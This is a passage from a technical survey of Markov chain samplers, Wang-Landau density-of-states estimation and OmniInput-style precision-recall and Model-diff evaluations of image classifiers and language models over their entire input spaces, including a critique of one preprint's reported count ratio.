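min(1, exp((1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(f(x₂) − f(x₁))))

If the hot chain's input x₂ has a higher f than the cold chain's input, the sampler always swaps them, and the cold chain continues from an input it might never have reached on its own. If x₂ has an f lower by 6, the sampler still swaps with probability 5% when the temperatures are 1 and 2, or 30% when they are 1 and 1.25.

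Chains rarely swap when their temperatures are too far apart, but closer temperatures require many chains to reach one hot enough to move freely. Zheng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Non-Convex Discrete Energy Landscapes*, use two discrete Langevin chains, one cold and one hot, with different step sizes. Liang, Jia and Zhou (2025), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering*, argue that two chains may rarely swap, so they add intermediate ones. After a short trial run, they choose the temperatures so that all neighbouring pairs swap at the same rate. They calculate the number of chains from the sum of the rejection rates between neighbours; a sum of 2 gives about four chains.

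### Choosing a sampler

Researchers long tested their samplers on different problems with different settings, so their results were hard to compare. *DISCS* (Goshvadi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared eight samplers on the same set of models from physics and statistics, graph optimisation problems, and neural networks for images and text. Three were older methods that use no gradients. The others included Gibbs-with-Gradients, the discrete Langevin proposal with an acceptance step, and the path auxiliary sampler, which chains many small changes into one proposal.

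The gradient-guided methods generally did better, and the gap widened with size. On Ising models, the results roughly followed a theoretical prediction about the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give the same precision. If the number of positions grows a hundredfold, the effective sample size should fall by a factor of 100 for random changes but by a factor of less than 5 for the path auxiliary sampler.

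No method was best on every task. The path auxiliary sampler did best on optimisation, and Discrete Langevin Monte Carlo did best on the physics and statistics models. On text, the best were a variant of Discrete Langevin Monte Carlo and the ordinary discrete Langevin proposal. According to *Discrete Langevin Sampler via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2022), which introduced Discrete Langevin Monte Carlo, the ordinary proposal uses rates copied from a continuous process, which are wrong for a process that moves in jumps.

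On text, the rule for weighting moves mattered more than the choice of gradient method. Weighting a move by the exponential of half the change in f is equivalent to weighting it by √t, where t = π(x′)/π(x). The weight t/(t + 1) also balances forward and reverse moves, but it never exceeds 1, so a single move with an enormous estimated ratio cannot receive nearly all the proposals. In the text task, BERT, an early language model, filled in four missing words in each of 20 sentences. Switching the discrete Langevin proposal to t/(t + 1) raised the share of distinct word pairs from 11.6% to 16.4% with little loss of quality. On Ising models, √t did better at high temperatures and t/(t + 1) did better at low ones. Goshvadi and colleagues suggest that large neural networks behave like Ising models at low temperatures.

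The text result is weak evidence that the sampler is useful for evaluation, though. Each chain ran for only 50 steps, and the team kept the five most probable of 25 completions. This tests how quickly a sampler generates varied, plausible text, but provides little evidence about whether it visits inputs in the right proportions.

Du and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 are more directly useful for choosing a step size. Starting from random tokens, a proposal that updated all positions at once changed several tokens per step and had a reasonably high acceptance rate. Once sentences had formed, it changed at most one token per step and proposed no change in about 15% of steps. They therefore started with this discrete Langevin type of proposal and later switched to a single-position sampler similar to Gibbs-with-Gradients. Parallel tempering works with either, but is worth the extra computation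 only when chains from different starting points settle in different regions.

### Text samplers that miss their target

Several earlier methods for text used gradients without drawing from the distribution they were supposed to. Du and colleagues examined three of them, all published in 2022 or 2023, and traced the errors to the way each one treats words as points in a continuous space:

- COLD runs Langevin dynamics through the whole space, including points that correspond to no word. The density it samples there can be quite unrelated to the probabilities of real sentences.
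- MuCoLa takes a Langevin step and then jumps to the nearest word. The gradients at the words do not determine the words' probabilities, so a chain that uses nothing else cannot reproduce them.
- SVS divides the space into regions, one around each word, and assumes that all regions have equal volume. This is false for real language models.

To measure the first two errors, the researchers built a toy language with two words, small enough that they could calculate every probability. COLD's distribution was far from the correct one. MuCoLa's came close at some step sizes but never matched it. They then ran MuCoLa on GPT-2 and compared its energies (here, the NLLs of whole sequences) with the average for 2,000 texts sampled directly from GPT-2. MuCoLa's energy fell at first and then settled at the wrong level, while the corrected samplers reached the right one.

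The corrected samplers also produced better text. In a test with 140 restaurant reviews per method, the combined sampler's reviews were about the requested type of food 99% of the time, compared with 92% for SVS and 58% for MuCoLa, and they were more fluent. Good sentences may be enough for generating text, but evaluation needs a correct sampler, because otherwise every count or failure rate computed from the samples refers to an unknown distribution.

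### Samplers from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to get chains out of regions where they have stayed too long. *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026) adds a history-dependent term to Gibbs-with-Gradients and related samplers to steer the chain away from regions it has already visited. *Beyond Reweighting* (2026) uses molecules and Ising models to compare the benefits of adding new kinds of moves and changing the probabilities of existing ones.

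Other researchers train a neural network to produce samples from π directly. Such networks are prone to mode collapse, in which whole groups of probable inputs are missing from the output. *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces* (He, Blessing and colleagues, 2026) presents DIG-IN, which learns from the exact effect of replacing the value at each site. It was the only method in the paper's comparison to avoid mode collapse on strongly aligned Ising and Potts models (the Potts model allows more than two values per site), and it handled grids of up to 2,500 sites. *Discrete Diffusion Models via Evolving Variational Autoregressive Networks* (2026) presents a more cautious approach, in which a trained network proposes moves inside a Markov chain.

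DIG-IN is probably the strongest of these methods on physics problems, but sampling 2,500 sites with a few possible values each is very different from sampling 25 tokens with 50,257 possible values each. Training on one such token sequence could require scoring all 1.26 million single-token replacements. For token sequences, a gradient-guided proposal with an acceptance step, and parallel tempering where necessary, is still more practical. Liu and colleagues use parallel tempering in *Model-diff*, and their gradient-based Wang-Landau method for counting inputs uses the Gibbs-with-Gradients proposal.

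### Signs of trouble during a run

An acceptance rate near zero is the easiest problem to notice. At 0.1%, a run of 100,000 steps contains only about 100 moves. The usual remedy is a smaller step size or a stronger penalty on distant words. Very high rates are suspicious too, because the sampler accepts nearly all tiny steps. For the path auxiliary sampler, Goshvadi and colleagues cite a theoretical optimum of 57.4%, and their software adjusts the step size automatically. Counting how often the input changes is also useful, because a proposal to change nothing is always accepted.

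Differences between chains are a more serious warning. The evaluator should start several chains from very different inputs, such as random tokens, a news report and a line of code, and compare both their values of f and their contents. If one chain's text is still about football after 50,000 steps and another's is about cookery, neither chain has sampled the whole distribution, even if their average NLLs are identical. For a language model at temperature 1, texts sampled directly from the model provide an independent check, as in Du and colleagues' experiment.

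At a low temperature, a sampler may produce repetitive text because its chain is stuck, or because it is working correctly and the most probable sequences are repetitive. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings* (2021) reports that lowering the temperature made a sampler's sentences more fluent but almost stopped it from moving to new ones. To avoid the second problem, Liu and colleagues set a lower limit on the NLL. If chains from different starts keep moving and still arrive at repetitive text, the target favours repetition, and the evaluator should raise the temperature or set such a limit. If each chain repeats its own phrase and no longer moves, it needs companion chains at higher temperatures or a better proposal.

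## Counting how many inputs give each output value

The output distribution ρ(z) is the number of inputs that produce each output value z. Logits and similar values are continuous, so an evaluator divides their range into bins, for example one per unit of logit, and counts the inputs in each bin. The counts are usually too large for a computer to store directly, so programs work with their logarithm, S(z) = ln ρ(z), which physicists call the entropy.

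Physicists worked with the same quantity long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Their inputs are the possible arrangements of a physical system, their output value is its energy, and they call ρ the density of states. For the strip of five pixels in the previous section, where f was twice the number of matching neighbours, 2 strips have an f of 0, 8 have an f of 2, 12 have an f of 4, 8 have an f of 6 and 2 have an f of 8. These counts are the density of states. Recognising the connection to physics let Liu and colleagues adapt an algorithm that physicists had used for about twenty years.

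Counting how many inputs give each output value requires a method that samples both rare and common values and tracks how much it oversampled the rare ones. A uniform sample falls almost entirely in the bins with the most inputs, and a Markov chain at a fixed temperature stays within a narrow band of output values, so neither gives counts over the whole range.

### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Suppose the counts were already known, and a Markov chain gave each input the weight 1/ρ(z), where z is its output value. The ρ(z) inputs that share a value would then have a total weight of ρ(z) × 1/ρ(z) = 1, so the chain would spend equal time at every output value. Wang and Landau (2001), in *Efficient, Multiple-Range Random Walk Algorithm to Calculate the Density of States*, used this in reverse. They start with a guess at the counts and correct it until the visits become even:

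1. Set the estimated log count Ŝ(z) to 0 for every output value, and the log update factor δ to 1.
2. Propose a random change to the current input. If it would change the output value from z to z′, accept it with probability min(1, exp(Ŝ(z) − Ŝ(z′))).
3. Add δ to Ŝ at the current output value, whether or not the input has changed, and record a visit there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the visits are roughly even. Wang and Landau require every output value to have at least 80% of the average number of visits.
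5. Halve δ, erase the record of visits but keep the estimates, and return to step 2. Stop when δ is tiny, such as 10⁻⁸, which takes 27 halvings.

Each visit to an output value makes the chain less likely to stay there or return, so it cannot remain among the common values indefinitely. With δ = 1, a visit multiplies the estimated count by 2.72. This moves the chain quickly across the range, but it is too coarse to distinguish a count of 4 from a count of 6, whose logarithms differ by only 0.41, so the later rounds supply the precision.

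Wang and Landau note in *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models* that the method works for any parameter, so z can be a logit or an NLL instead of an energy. *Density of States in Neural Networks* uses it to count the possible settings of a network's weights by the loss they produce. If the reference distribution is not uniform, the evaluator can multiply each input's weight by its reference probability, so that the algorithm estimates the probability of each output value instead of a count.

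### A worked example with four bits

In this example, the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, and the output value is the number of ones. The true counts for zero to four ones are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. The table shows the first seven steps of one possible run, which starts at 0011 with δ = 1.

| Step | Proposed string | Acceptance probability | Result | Ŝ for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
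| 1 | 0111 | 1 | accepted | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0110 | 1 | accepted | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1110 | 1 | accepted | 0, 0, 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 | 1010 | 1 | accepted | 0, 0, 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 1000 | 1 | accepted | 0, 1, 2, 2, 0 |
| 6 | 1001 | 0.37 | rejected | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| 7 | 0000 | 1 | accepted | 1, 2, 2, 2, 0 |

By step 6, the chain has made two visits to strings with two ones, so it is less likely to move to one again. It stays at 1000 for that step, and at step 7 it moves to 0000, the only string with no ones.

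When the estimates equal the true log counts, the chain visits each output value equally often. From a string with one 1, the chain proposes 0000 a quarter of the time and always accepts it. From 0000, it always proposes a string with one 1 and accepts a quarter of the time, because there is one string with no ones and there are four with one 1. Moves in the two directions therefore balance if the chain spends equal time at the two output values. The same calculation works for the other neighbouring pairs, so the chain spends a fifth of its time at each of the five values. The string 0000 alone gets a fifth of the visits, while each of the six strings with two ones gets a thirtieth.

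The algorithm gives only the ratios between counts, because adding the same constant to every Ŝ doesn't change step 2. For example, a run might end with log estimates of 50, 51.39, 51.79, 51.39 and 50. Exponentiating them gives the ratios 1 : 4 : 6 : 4 : 1, and since there are 16 strings in total, the counts are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. For the Ising model, Wang and Landau set the scale using the known number of lowest-energy arrangements, which is two (all spins up and all spins down). For neural networks, *OMNIINPUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the known size of the input space. This works only if the run has found the fullest bins, because they contain nearly all the inputs.

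### How well the algorithm works in physics

Wang and Landau estimated log counts for a 32 by 32 Ising grid, for which exact counts are available, with an average relative error of 0.035%. The log counts near the peak are about 700, so even an error of 0.035% there would put the count itself off by about 28%. This is still very accurate for a histogram whose counts range from 2 to more than 10³⁰⁰.

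They also ran the method on a grid of 256 by 256 sites, which has about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ possible arrangements, far more than the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images in the MNIST space. The size of a space alone therefore doesn't make counting difficult. But the grid needed 6.1 million sweeps, or about 400 billion steps if each sweep is one attempted flip per site. Each step takes little computation because the effect of a flip depends only on the neighbouring sites, whereas a neural network must process the whole changed image.

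To speed up sampling on the large grid, Wang and Landau split the energy range into 15 overlapping parts and ran a separate chain in each, rejecting any move that left its part. They then joined the results where the parts overlapped. This can also save time for a neural network, but a chain confined to one part can't move between two groups of inputs with similar logits if the only path between them passes through much higher or lower logits.

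### Using the model's gradient

Liu and colleagues replaced the random proposals in step 2 with those of Gibbs-with-Gradients, which favours single changes that the gradient predicts will raise the target probability. In Wang-Landau sampling, the logarithm of the target is −Ŝ(z), apart from a constant. The predicted effect of change i is therefore

dᵢ = −Ŝ′(z) × (predicted change in z)

where Ŝ′(z) is the slope of the estimated log count. The model's gradient supplies the second factor. The first is a problem, because a histogram is flat inside each bin and jumps at the edges, so it has no useful slope. Liu and colleagues solve this by interpolating between bins. Where the log count rises with z, the proposals then favour changes that lower z, and where it falls, they favour changes that raise z. Either way, the chain heads for output values with fewer inputs.

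In the four-bit example, at the string 0001, a line through the log counts on either side (0 for no ones, 1.79 for two) has a slope of 0.90. Removing the 1 lowers z by one, so dᵢ is 0.90 for that change and −0.90 for each of the other three. Weighting each change by exp(dᵢ/2) gives 0000 a 45% chance of being the next proposal, compared with 25% for random flips. The acceptance rule corrects for this difference. The chain then leaves 0000 with probability 45% per step instead of 25%, so it moves between the rare and the common values nearly twice as often.

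The implementation has 400 bins, one for each unit of logit from −300 to 100, and each round starts from a real test image. It counts visits as even when the gap between the most and least visited bins is smaller than the average number of visits per bin, which is a looser test than the one used in physics. With an average of 1,000 visits, the least visited bin could have 600 and the most visited 1,500, while the original rule would require at least 800 in every bin. Nobody knows beforehand which of the 400 bins a network's outputs can fall into, so in practice such a test can cover only the bins the chain has already reached.

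### Results on image classifiers

The first experiment used the 5 by 5 black-and-white images. A small convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, had learned to distinguish zeros from ones in this format with 99.7% accuracy. The histogram from gradient-based Wang-Landau almost exactly matched the one from enumerating all 2²⁵ images. It had a single broad peak around a logit of −5 rather than a separate peak for each digit, so the network classified most possible images as zeros.

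Liu and colleagues then trained a similar network on full-size MNIST zeros and ones, and it reached 97.8% accuracy. The gradient-based sampler covered logits from about −55 to 18 within two rounds. The plain algorithm covered only −55 to −53 in 60 million steps, which took about ten days. At that speed, roughly 70 steps per second, the 400 billion steps of the large Ising run would take about 180 years.

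The width of the bins may explain much of the difference. The reported log count falls by about 2,000 between −55 and −20, an average of 57 per bin. Wang and Landau's original acceptance rule treats all inputs in a bin alike, so a chain that follows it drifts to the edge with the most inputs. If the count falls by a factor of e⁵⁷ across one bin, the chain is near the other edge only about once in 10²⁴ steps, and no update to the bin as a whole can change that. An interpolated histogram slopes within the bin, so it can move the chain across. If the plain version used the raw histogram, the experiment tested interpolation and gradients together. Running random proposals with an interpolated histogram, or with much narrower bins, would separate the two effects.

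The histogram peaked near −55, at the lower end of the range, and fell steadily as the logit rose. Real test images had logits between −20 and 12, far from the peak. To see what other images had logits in this range, the researchers collected 200 images for each group of five logit values. They made 50,000 pixel changes between one image and the next, about 64 per pixel, so each image should retain little trace of the one before. They found no recognisable digits among the hundreds of images they inspected, even though each round had started from a digit. The images with higher logits tended to have darker backgrounds, which suggests that the network relied more on the background than on the shape of the digit.

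The test set contains digits with these logits, but they are too rare among all the images with the same logit to appear in the sample. By the rule of three, if 200 independent images include no digits, the share of digits is below about 1.5%, as long as the sampler weights the images in each group correctly.

The third model, ResNet-18, is a deeper network that classified every test image correctly. In the first round, the sampler covered logits from about −220 to −33 but found no inputs with higher logits. The researchers had to direct it to the range from −30 to 20, where the real digits lie. The run had not converged, and they drew no conclusions about the counts. A chain can therefore pass a test for even visits by visiting every value from −220 to −33 equally often, while missing all the inputs that matter most to a user.

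### A ceiling on the reported counts

Whether a histogram has converged is hard to prove, but the size of the input space provides an easy test. No bin can contain more inputs than the whole space, and a bin that the chain has visited contains at least one. The log counts of two visited bins can therefore differ by at most the logarithm of the size of the space. For 28 by 28 images with 256 brightness levels, this ceiling is

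ln(256⁷⁸⁴) = 784 × ln 256 ≈ 4,347

For sequences of 25 GPT-2 tokens it is 271, and for four bits it is 2.8.

One ratio in the preprint of the gradient-based Wang-Landau paper fails this test. Liu and colleagues report there that images with a logit of 18 are rarer than those around −55 by a factor of e⁵⁵⁰⁰. The space contains 256⁷⁸⁴ images, or about e⁴³⁴⁷, so even if all of them had a logit near −55, the expected number at 18 would be e⁻¹¹⁵³, or about 10⁻⁵⁰¹. The sampler found images at 18, so the estimated ratio is too large by a factor of at least e¹¹⁵³. An exponent of 5500 would be possible in base 2, because 256⁷⁸⁴ equals 2⁶²⁷², but the preprint uses e and its algorithm adds natural logarithms. In the abstract in the ICML 2023 proceedings, Liu and colleagues give no such factor and state only that the networks map most unrecognisable images to very negative logits.

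The true maximum is probably much lower than 4,347. If the pixels of one image with a logit of 18 can each switch between two neighbouring brightness levels, in any combination, without moving the logit out of its bin, then that bin contains at least 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about e⁵⁴³. The largest possible gap then falls to about 3,800.

The impossible figure means the histogram had not converged at its upper end. Nothing in the algorithm limits Ŝ, and every step near −55 adds δ to Ŝ there. If the chain takes a long time to leave that region, the gap in Ŝ between −55 and the values not yet reached reflects the delay rather than the number of images. Later visits to the rare values should close the gap, but each halving of δ slows this. The published histogram came from the fifth round. If δ started at 1 and halved after each round, it was 1/16 by then, so reducing the gap by 1,153 would take more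 than 18,000 extra visits to the bin at 18. A looser test of whether visits are even makes δ more likely to shrink before the large errors are gone.

The preprint's other figure, a factor of e²⁰⁰⁰ at a logit of −20, is below the ceiling, but it comes from the same unfinished histogram and so also deserves little trust. The finding that images with high logits exist and look like noise is more secure, because it rests on images that people inspected, not on the counts. An evaluator can also test the fullest bins, at the other end of the histogram, with direct Monte Carlo. A few thousand uniformly random images should fall into them in the proportions the histogram gives.

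### Parallel tempering and histogram reweighting

The alternative is to sample at fixed temperatures and calculate the counts afterwards. A chain with the target exp(z/T) visits an output value in proportion to the number of inputs that have it, multiplied by their common weight. If H(z) is the number of visits, then

H(z) ∝ ρ(z) exp(z/T), so ρ(z) ∝ H(z) exp(−z/T)

This calculation is called histogram reweighting. In the four-bit example, T can be set so that each additional 1 doubles a string's weight. The five output values then have total weights of 1, 8, 24, 32 and 16, which add up to 81. In 8,100 independent samples, the expected numbers of visits are 100, 800, 2,400, 3,200 and 1,600. Dividing these by the weights of the individual strings (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) gives 100, 400, 600, 400 and 100, which matches the correct ratio of 1:4:6:4:1.

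One temperature is enough for four bits, but in a large space each chain covers only a narrow band of output values. It rarely or never visits values outside that band, and Wang and Landau point out that the resulting poor statistics severely limit reweighting in large systems. Parallel tempering runs chains at a series of temperatures, and their bands overlap. Each chain gives the log counts in its band up to an unknown constant, and the evaluator chooses the constants so that neighbouring chains agree where they overlap. Errors accumulate across these joins. If each of 20 joins is independently off by 5%, the ratio between the two ends is typically off by about 22%.

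The main advantage of this method is that the target distributions stay fixed during sampling, so standard Markov chain theory applies and an evaluator can check each chain separately. The gradient-guided samplers of the previous section can do the sampling if they keep the acceptance step. DREAM, a replica-exchange sampler by Zheng and colleagues, keeps it.

Some output values are hard to reach at any temperature. A chain at temperature T most often visits the output value z where S(z) + z/T is highest. If the curve of S bends downwards everywhere, each output value is the most likely one at some temperature (a negative one where S rises with z). If part of the curve bends upwards, no temperature makes the values in that part the most likely, and the distribution of the chain's outputs has two peaks with a gap between them. Wang and Landau found this in the Potts model with ten values per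 site on a grid of 200 by 200. At the critical temperature, the energies between the two peaks were up to about a billion times rarer than those at the peaks. Chains at neighbouring temperatures then hardly ever swap, because they are on opposite sides of the gap.

Wang-Landau sampling does not have this weakness, because it gives every output value equal weight whatever the shape of the curve. The cliff in the ResNet-18 histogram may be a gap of this kind, in which case tempering would work poorly there. Where the log count changes smoothly, tempering is safer because its errors are easier to detect.

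### What is proved about convergence

Liu and colleagues did not prove that their combined method converges. Gibbs-with-Gradients and Wang-Landau sampling each have guarantees, but those for Gibbs-with-Gradients assume a fixed target, and Wang-Landau sampling changes the target after every step. Wang and Landau acknowledged that their chain therefore violates detailed balance, especially early in a run, and argued that the violation shrinks in proportion to δ.

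*The Wang-Landau Algorithm as Stochastic Optimization and Its Acceleration* (2019) puts the plain algorithm on firmer ground by showing that it is a form of stochastic gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. A function with the required minimum, for K output values, is

h(Ŝ) = ln Σ exp(S(z) − Ŝ(z)) + (1/K) Σ Ŝ(z)

where both sums run over all output values. The slope of h with respect to one estimate Ŝ(z) is 1/K − p(z), where p(z) is the share of time that a chain would spend at z with the current estimates. The slope is zero for every z only when all the shares equal 1/K, which means that the visits are even and the estimates are right up to a constant. Stepping downhill by δ therefore adds δ × (p(z) − 1/K) to each estimate. The algorithm adds δ at the value it is visiting, which on average adds δ × p(z), and the missing δ/K is the same for all values and so does not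 affect the ratios.

The function is convex, so the estimates cannot settle in a false minimum. The paper also proves that the log estimates almost surely stay within a bounded region, and it derives a rate of convergence from this. The theory does not require a particular Markov chain for estimating the slope, so it might extend to gradient-guided proposals. A proof would have to show that such a chain moves well enough under every set of estimates it may encounter, and account for the interpolation between bins.

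Seen as gradient descent, the algorithm also has a weakness in its step size, δ. If δ halves after rounds of similar length, the remaining updates add up to a limited amount, and they can't remove an error larger than that. Belardinelli and Pereyra (2007), in *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states*, instead make δ shrink in proportion to 1/t in the later part of a run, where t is the running time. The sum of 1/t grows without limit, so the algorithm can still correct an error however late it shows up. The change is simple, and an evaluator who uses Wang-Landau sampling on a neural network should probably adopt it.

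Later work on neural networks has concentrated on speed. The sampler in *OMNIINPUT* changes many pixels at once with the discrete Langevin proposal, and replaces the slope of the log count with a number β that the program chooses. One version draws β at random from a fixed range and uses it for both the forward and the reverse move, which is valid as long as the draw does not depend on the current input. In the other version, β pushes the chain towards higher logits until it reaches the highest one known, and then back down. If the current bin still has too few visits, β drops to 0.1 so that the chain stays there longer. The reverse move may start from a bin with enough visits and would then have a different β, so treating the two as equal makes the acceptance probability wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe these changes as heuristic.

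They left out the ordinary ResNet trained on MNIST because of its known sampling problems, and marked the output distribution of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 photographs as not yet converged. They compared their sampled images for the CIFAR-10 network with those from a separate Langevin-like sampler and found the same kinds of unrecognisable patterns. This supports their description of the images, but two samplers can find similar images and still give enormously different estimates of how many there are.

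*OmniInput* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models, including versions of GPT-2 and OLMo, after another check against enumeration. Such a check can reveal a mistake in the formula or the program, but it cannot show that a run on a large model has lasted long enough, because the check uses a small input space, where the chain doesn't have far to travel.

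## Turning counts into precision, recall and model comparisons

A histogram of output values gives the number of inputs to which a model assigns a high score, but people have to judge whether those inputs deserve one. Liu and colleagues built OmniInput, first released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, to combine these counts with human judgments. A sampler estimates the counts and collects inputs from every bin, and people score some of the inputs in each bin. OmniInput then uses the counts and scores to produce estimates for the whole input space.

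### Precision and recall over an input space

Precision is the share of the inputs a model labels positive that are actually positive. Recall is the share of all positive inputs that the model labels positive. For a classifier that recognises the digit 1, an input is positive if people see a 1 in it.

Let ρ(z) be the number of inputs in the bin with logit z, and r(z) the average score, from 0 to 1, that people give to the inputs sampled from it. The bin then contains about r(z)ρ(z) positive inputs. If the classifier labels every input with a logit of at least λ as a 1, adding up the bins from λ upwards gives

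precision(λ) = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z)

recall(λ) = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / P

where P is the number of positive inputs in the whole space. Lowering λ one bin at a time traces a precision-recall curve. For a language model, which should give sensible text a low NLL, the sums run over the bins below λ instead.

Multiplying every count by the same number leaves precision unchanged, so relative counts are enough to calculate it. Recall is harder to calculate because nobody knows P, the total number of recognisable 1s. Finding P would also require scoring the bins where the classifier detects no 1. If such a bin holds 10¹⁰⁰⁰ images and one in a million is a recognisable 1, the bin contains 10⁹⁹⁴ recognisable 1s, but a sample of 50 images would almost certainly include none.

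OmniInput therefore gives recall only up to the unknown constant 1/P. That constant depends on the input space and on human judgement but not on the model, so the ratio between two models' sums is also the ratio between their recalls. The comparison requires accurate counts, because an error of 1 in a log count changes that bin's contribution by a factor of 2.7. The log counts in the previous section had much larger errors.

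In the following example, three bins contain 1, 100 and 10,000 inputs, and their average scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Bins above the threshold | Inputs | Positive inputs | Precision | Recall relative to the last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest only | 1 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.04% |
| Highest two | 101 | 60.9 | 0.603 | 3.0% |
| All three | 10,101 | 2,060.9 | 0.204 | 100% |

The overall precision depends almost entirely on the largest bin. If people had scored the highest bin 0 instead of 0.9, the result would still round to 0.204. If they had scored the largest bin 0.3 instead of 0.2, it would rise to 0.303.

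### How many inputs people have to score

For one classifier of handwritten zeros and ones, the sampler produced at least 300 images in each of 40 bins. The researchers computed the precision-recall curve using between 10 and 50 labelled images per bin, and it changed little once they used 40 or 50. Labelling 50 images per bin takes 2,000 labels, compared with 60,000 for the MNIST training set.

A stable curve can still have a sizeable error. With 50 independent labels and a true score of 0.2, the standard error for a bin is about 0.06. In the example above, nearly all of that error carries over to the overall precision. Using all 150 labels on the largest bin would reduce the error to about 0.03, but would leave no labels for the other points on the curve.

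People also disagree about what an image shows. When three people labelled the same images, their scores differed to varying degrees for every model except one convolutional network, whose high-logit images contained no digits and so left little room for disagreement.

The researchers tried to replace the human scores with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure that compares two sets of images using a neural network's features, with a lower distance meaning the sets are more alike. It followed the human scores within some models, but could be badly wrong between models. For a ResNet trained with augmented data, people gave the images at a logit of 43 an average score of 0.9, and their distance from real images was 360. For the convolutional network, the images at a logit of 12 scored 0, and their distance was 346. By this measure, noise was slightly closer to real images than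 recognisable digits were. Nobody had checked that the network's features were meaningful for such unusual images.

### Results on classifiers

The augmented ResNet's scores rose from 0.83 at a logit of 40 to 0.90 at 43, so most of its highest-logit inputs were images of the digit 1. The convolutional network scored 0 at every logit from 9 to 12. The same sampler found recognisable digits for a generative model of ones, which is some evidence that the noise in the convolutional network's samples came from the network rather than the sampler.

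Another ResNet correctly classified 93.34% of test photographs as aeroplanes or cars. The researchers examined 299 bins with about 100 sampled images each and concluded that the model's precision over the input space was almost zero.

This is a harsh test of a classifier trained only to tell aeroplanes from cars. It was never trained to reject noise, and noise fills so much of the space that accepting even one noise image in a billion would bring precision close to zero. The researchers accept that training explains the failure, but argue that a model open to any input must also learn which inputs are plausible. They speculate that a classifier with perfect precision and recall over the whole space would also work as an image generator, because a Markov chain that moved towards the classifier's high scores would reach only real examples.

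The test is therefore useful for a system that must reject irrelevant inputs. If another component filters them out first, ordinary test accuracy is more informative.

For text, the researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, and it reached 91% accuracy. They sampled inputs of 66 tokens, the length of the longest sentence in the dataset, and of 10 tokens, a typical length. At 66 tokens, they had 15 bins with around 200 inputs each. The inputs with high positive scores were strings of unrelated words that included a few such as "dazzling", and precision was close to zero.

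The researchers concluded that the classifier relies mostly on positive keywords and does not understand grammar. The samples show that keywords are enough to produce a high score in nonsense text, but not that the classifier ignores grammar in real sentences. Testing that would require pairs such as "dazzling" and "far from dazzling".

The samples also appear to be closely related. All five of the 66-token examples printed for one logit value have "dazzling" as the second word and "textual" as the third. "Textual" is not much of a sign that a film is good, so the most likely explanation is that the chain had not yet replaced those words. Two hundred such inputs contain much less information than 200 independent ones. The printed 10-token examples don't share words in this way.

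### Results on language models

For GPT-2 small with 25 tokens, the researchers examined 30 bins, each 0.1 wide in average NLL, with 30 to 300 distinct texts per bin. For GPT-2 small with 100 tokens, they examined 10 bins with 280 to 860 texts each. For Llama 2 with 25 tokens, they examined 10 bins with 73 to 370 texts each.

GPT-2's samples are repetitive at the lowest NLLs and barely understandable above 5. Some of those in between contain plausible sentences, and one with an NLL around 3.5 contains what looks like a company's address. A precision-recall curve can show this pattern, but the largest bin dominates even more than in the three-bin example. If the counts grow at the maximum rate calculated earlier, they increase about twelvefold per bin at 25 tokens, and the last bin below the threshold contains 92% of all inputs below it. At 100 tokens the factor is about 22,000, and the last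 bin contains 99.995%. The precision for the whole range then depends almost entirely on the few hundred texts sampled from that bin, and the readable texts at lower NLLs barely affect it.

### Comparing two models with Model-diff

Model-diff, which Liu and colleagues released in December 2024, uses the same counts to compare two language models. For each model, a sampler collects texts whose NLL lies in a chosen band and estimates how many texts there are at each NLL. The program then draws an NLL in proportion to its count, picks one of the collected texts with that NLL, and scores it with the other model. It records D, model A's NLL minus model B's. The team made 100,000 draws for the GPT-2 models and 50,000 for the others.

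Using texts from both models avoids favouring either one, but the two samples have no common scale. A hundred texts from A might represent 10⁴⁰ texts, and a hundred from B 10⁴¹. The program also cannot scale the counts to the size of the whole input space, because its chains stay at low NLLs.

The solution is to use the texts that both models place in the band. If X_A and X_B are the two full sets and s_A is the share of A's sample that also falls in B's band, then s_A approaches |X_A ∩ X_B|/|X_A| as the sample grows. The corresponding share s_B approaches |X_A ∩ X_B|/|X_B|. The intersection is the same in both, so

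|X_B|/|X_A| = s_A/s_B

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a set A of five inputs and a set B of six, which have four inputs in common. If 80 of 100 inputs sampled from A and 200 of 300 sampled from B are in both sets, the estimated ratio of B's size to A's is 0.8/0.667 = 1.2, which matches the true ratio of 6/5. Dividing each sample's counts by its number of shared inputs puts all the counts on one scale.

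The first two rows of the table below compare sampled and enumerated results for two toy models trained on eight-digit strings whose digits add up to a multiple of 30. All figures are relative to the first column of numbers.

| Models A and B | Texts from A: B's NLL higher | Texts from A: B's NLL lower | Texts from B: A's NLL lower | Texts from B: A's NLL higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy small and large, sampled | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
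| Toy small and large, enumerated | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 small and medium, 25 tokens, NLL 2 to 4 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 small and medium, 100 tokens, NLL 4 to 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.84 |
| Llama and Llama 2, 25 tokens, NLL 3.5 to 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

The sampled ratios for the toy models are within about 4% of the true ones, so the formula and the program work when the two sets overlap heavily. Adding the columns for each model gives the relative sizes of the sets. Llama 2 has about 1.6 times as many texts in its band as Llama, and the sets for the two GPT-2 models are practically equal in size at 25 tokens.

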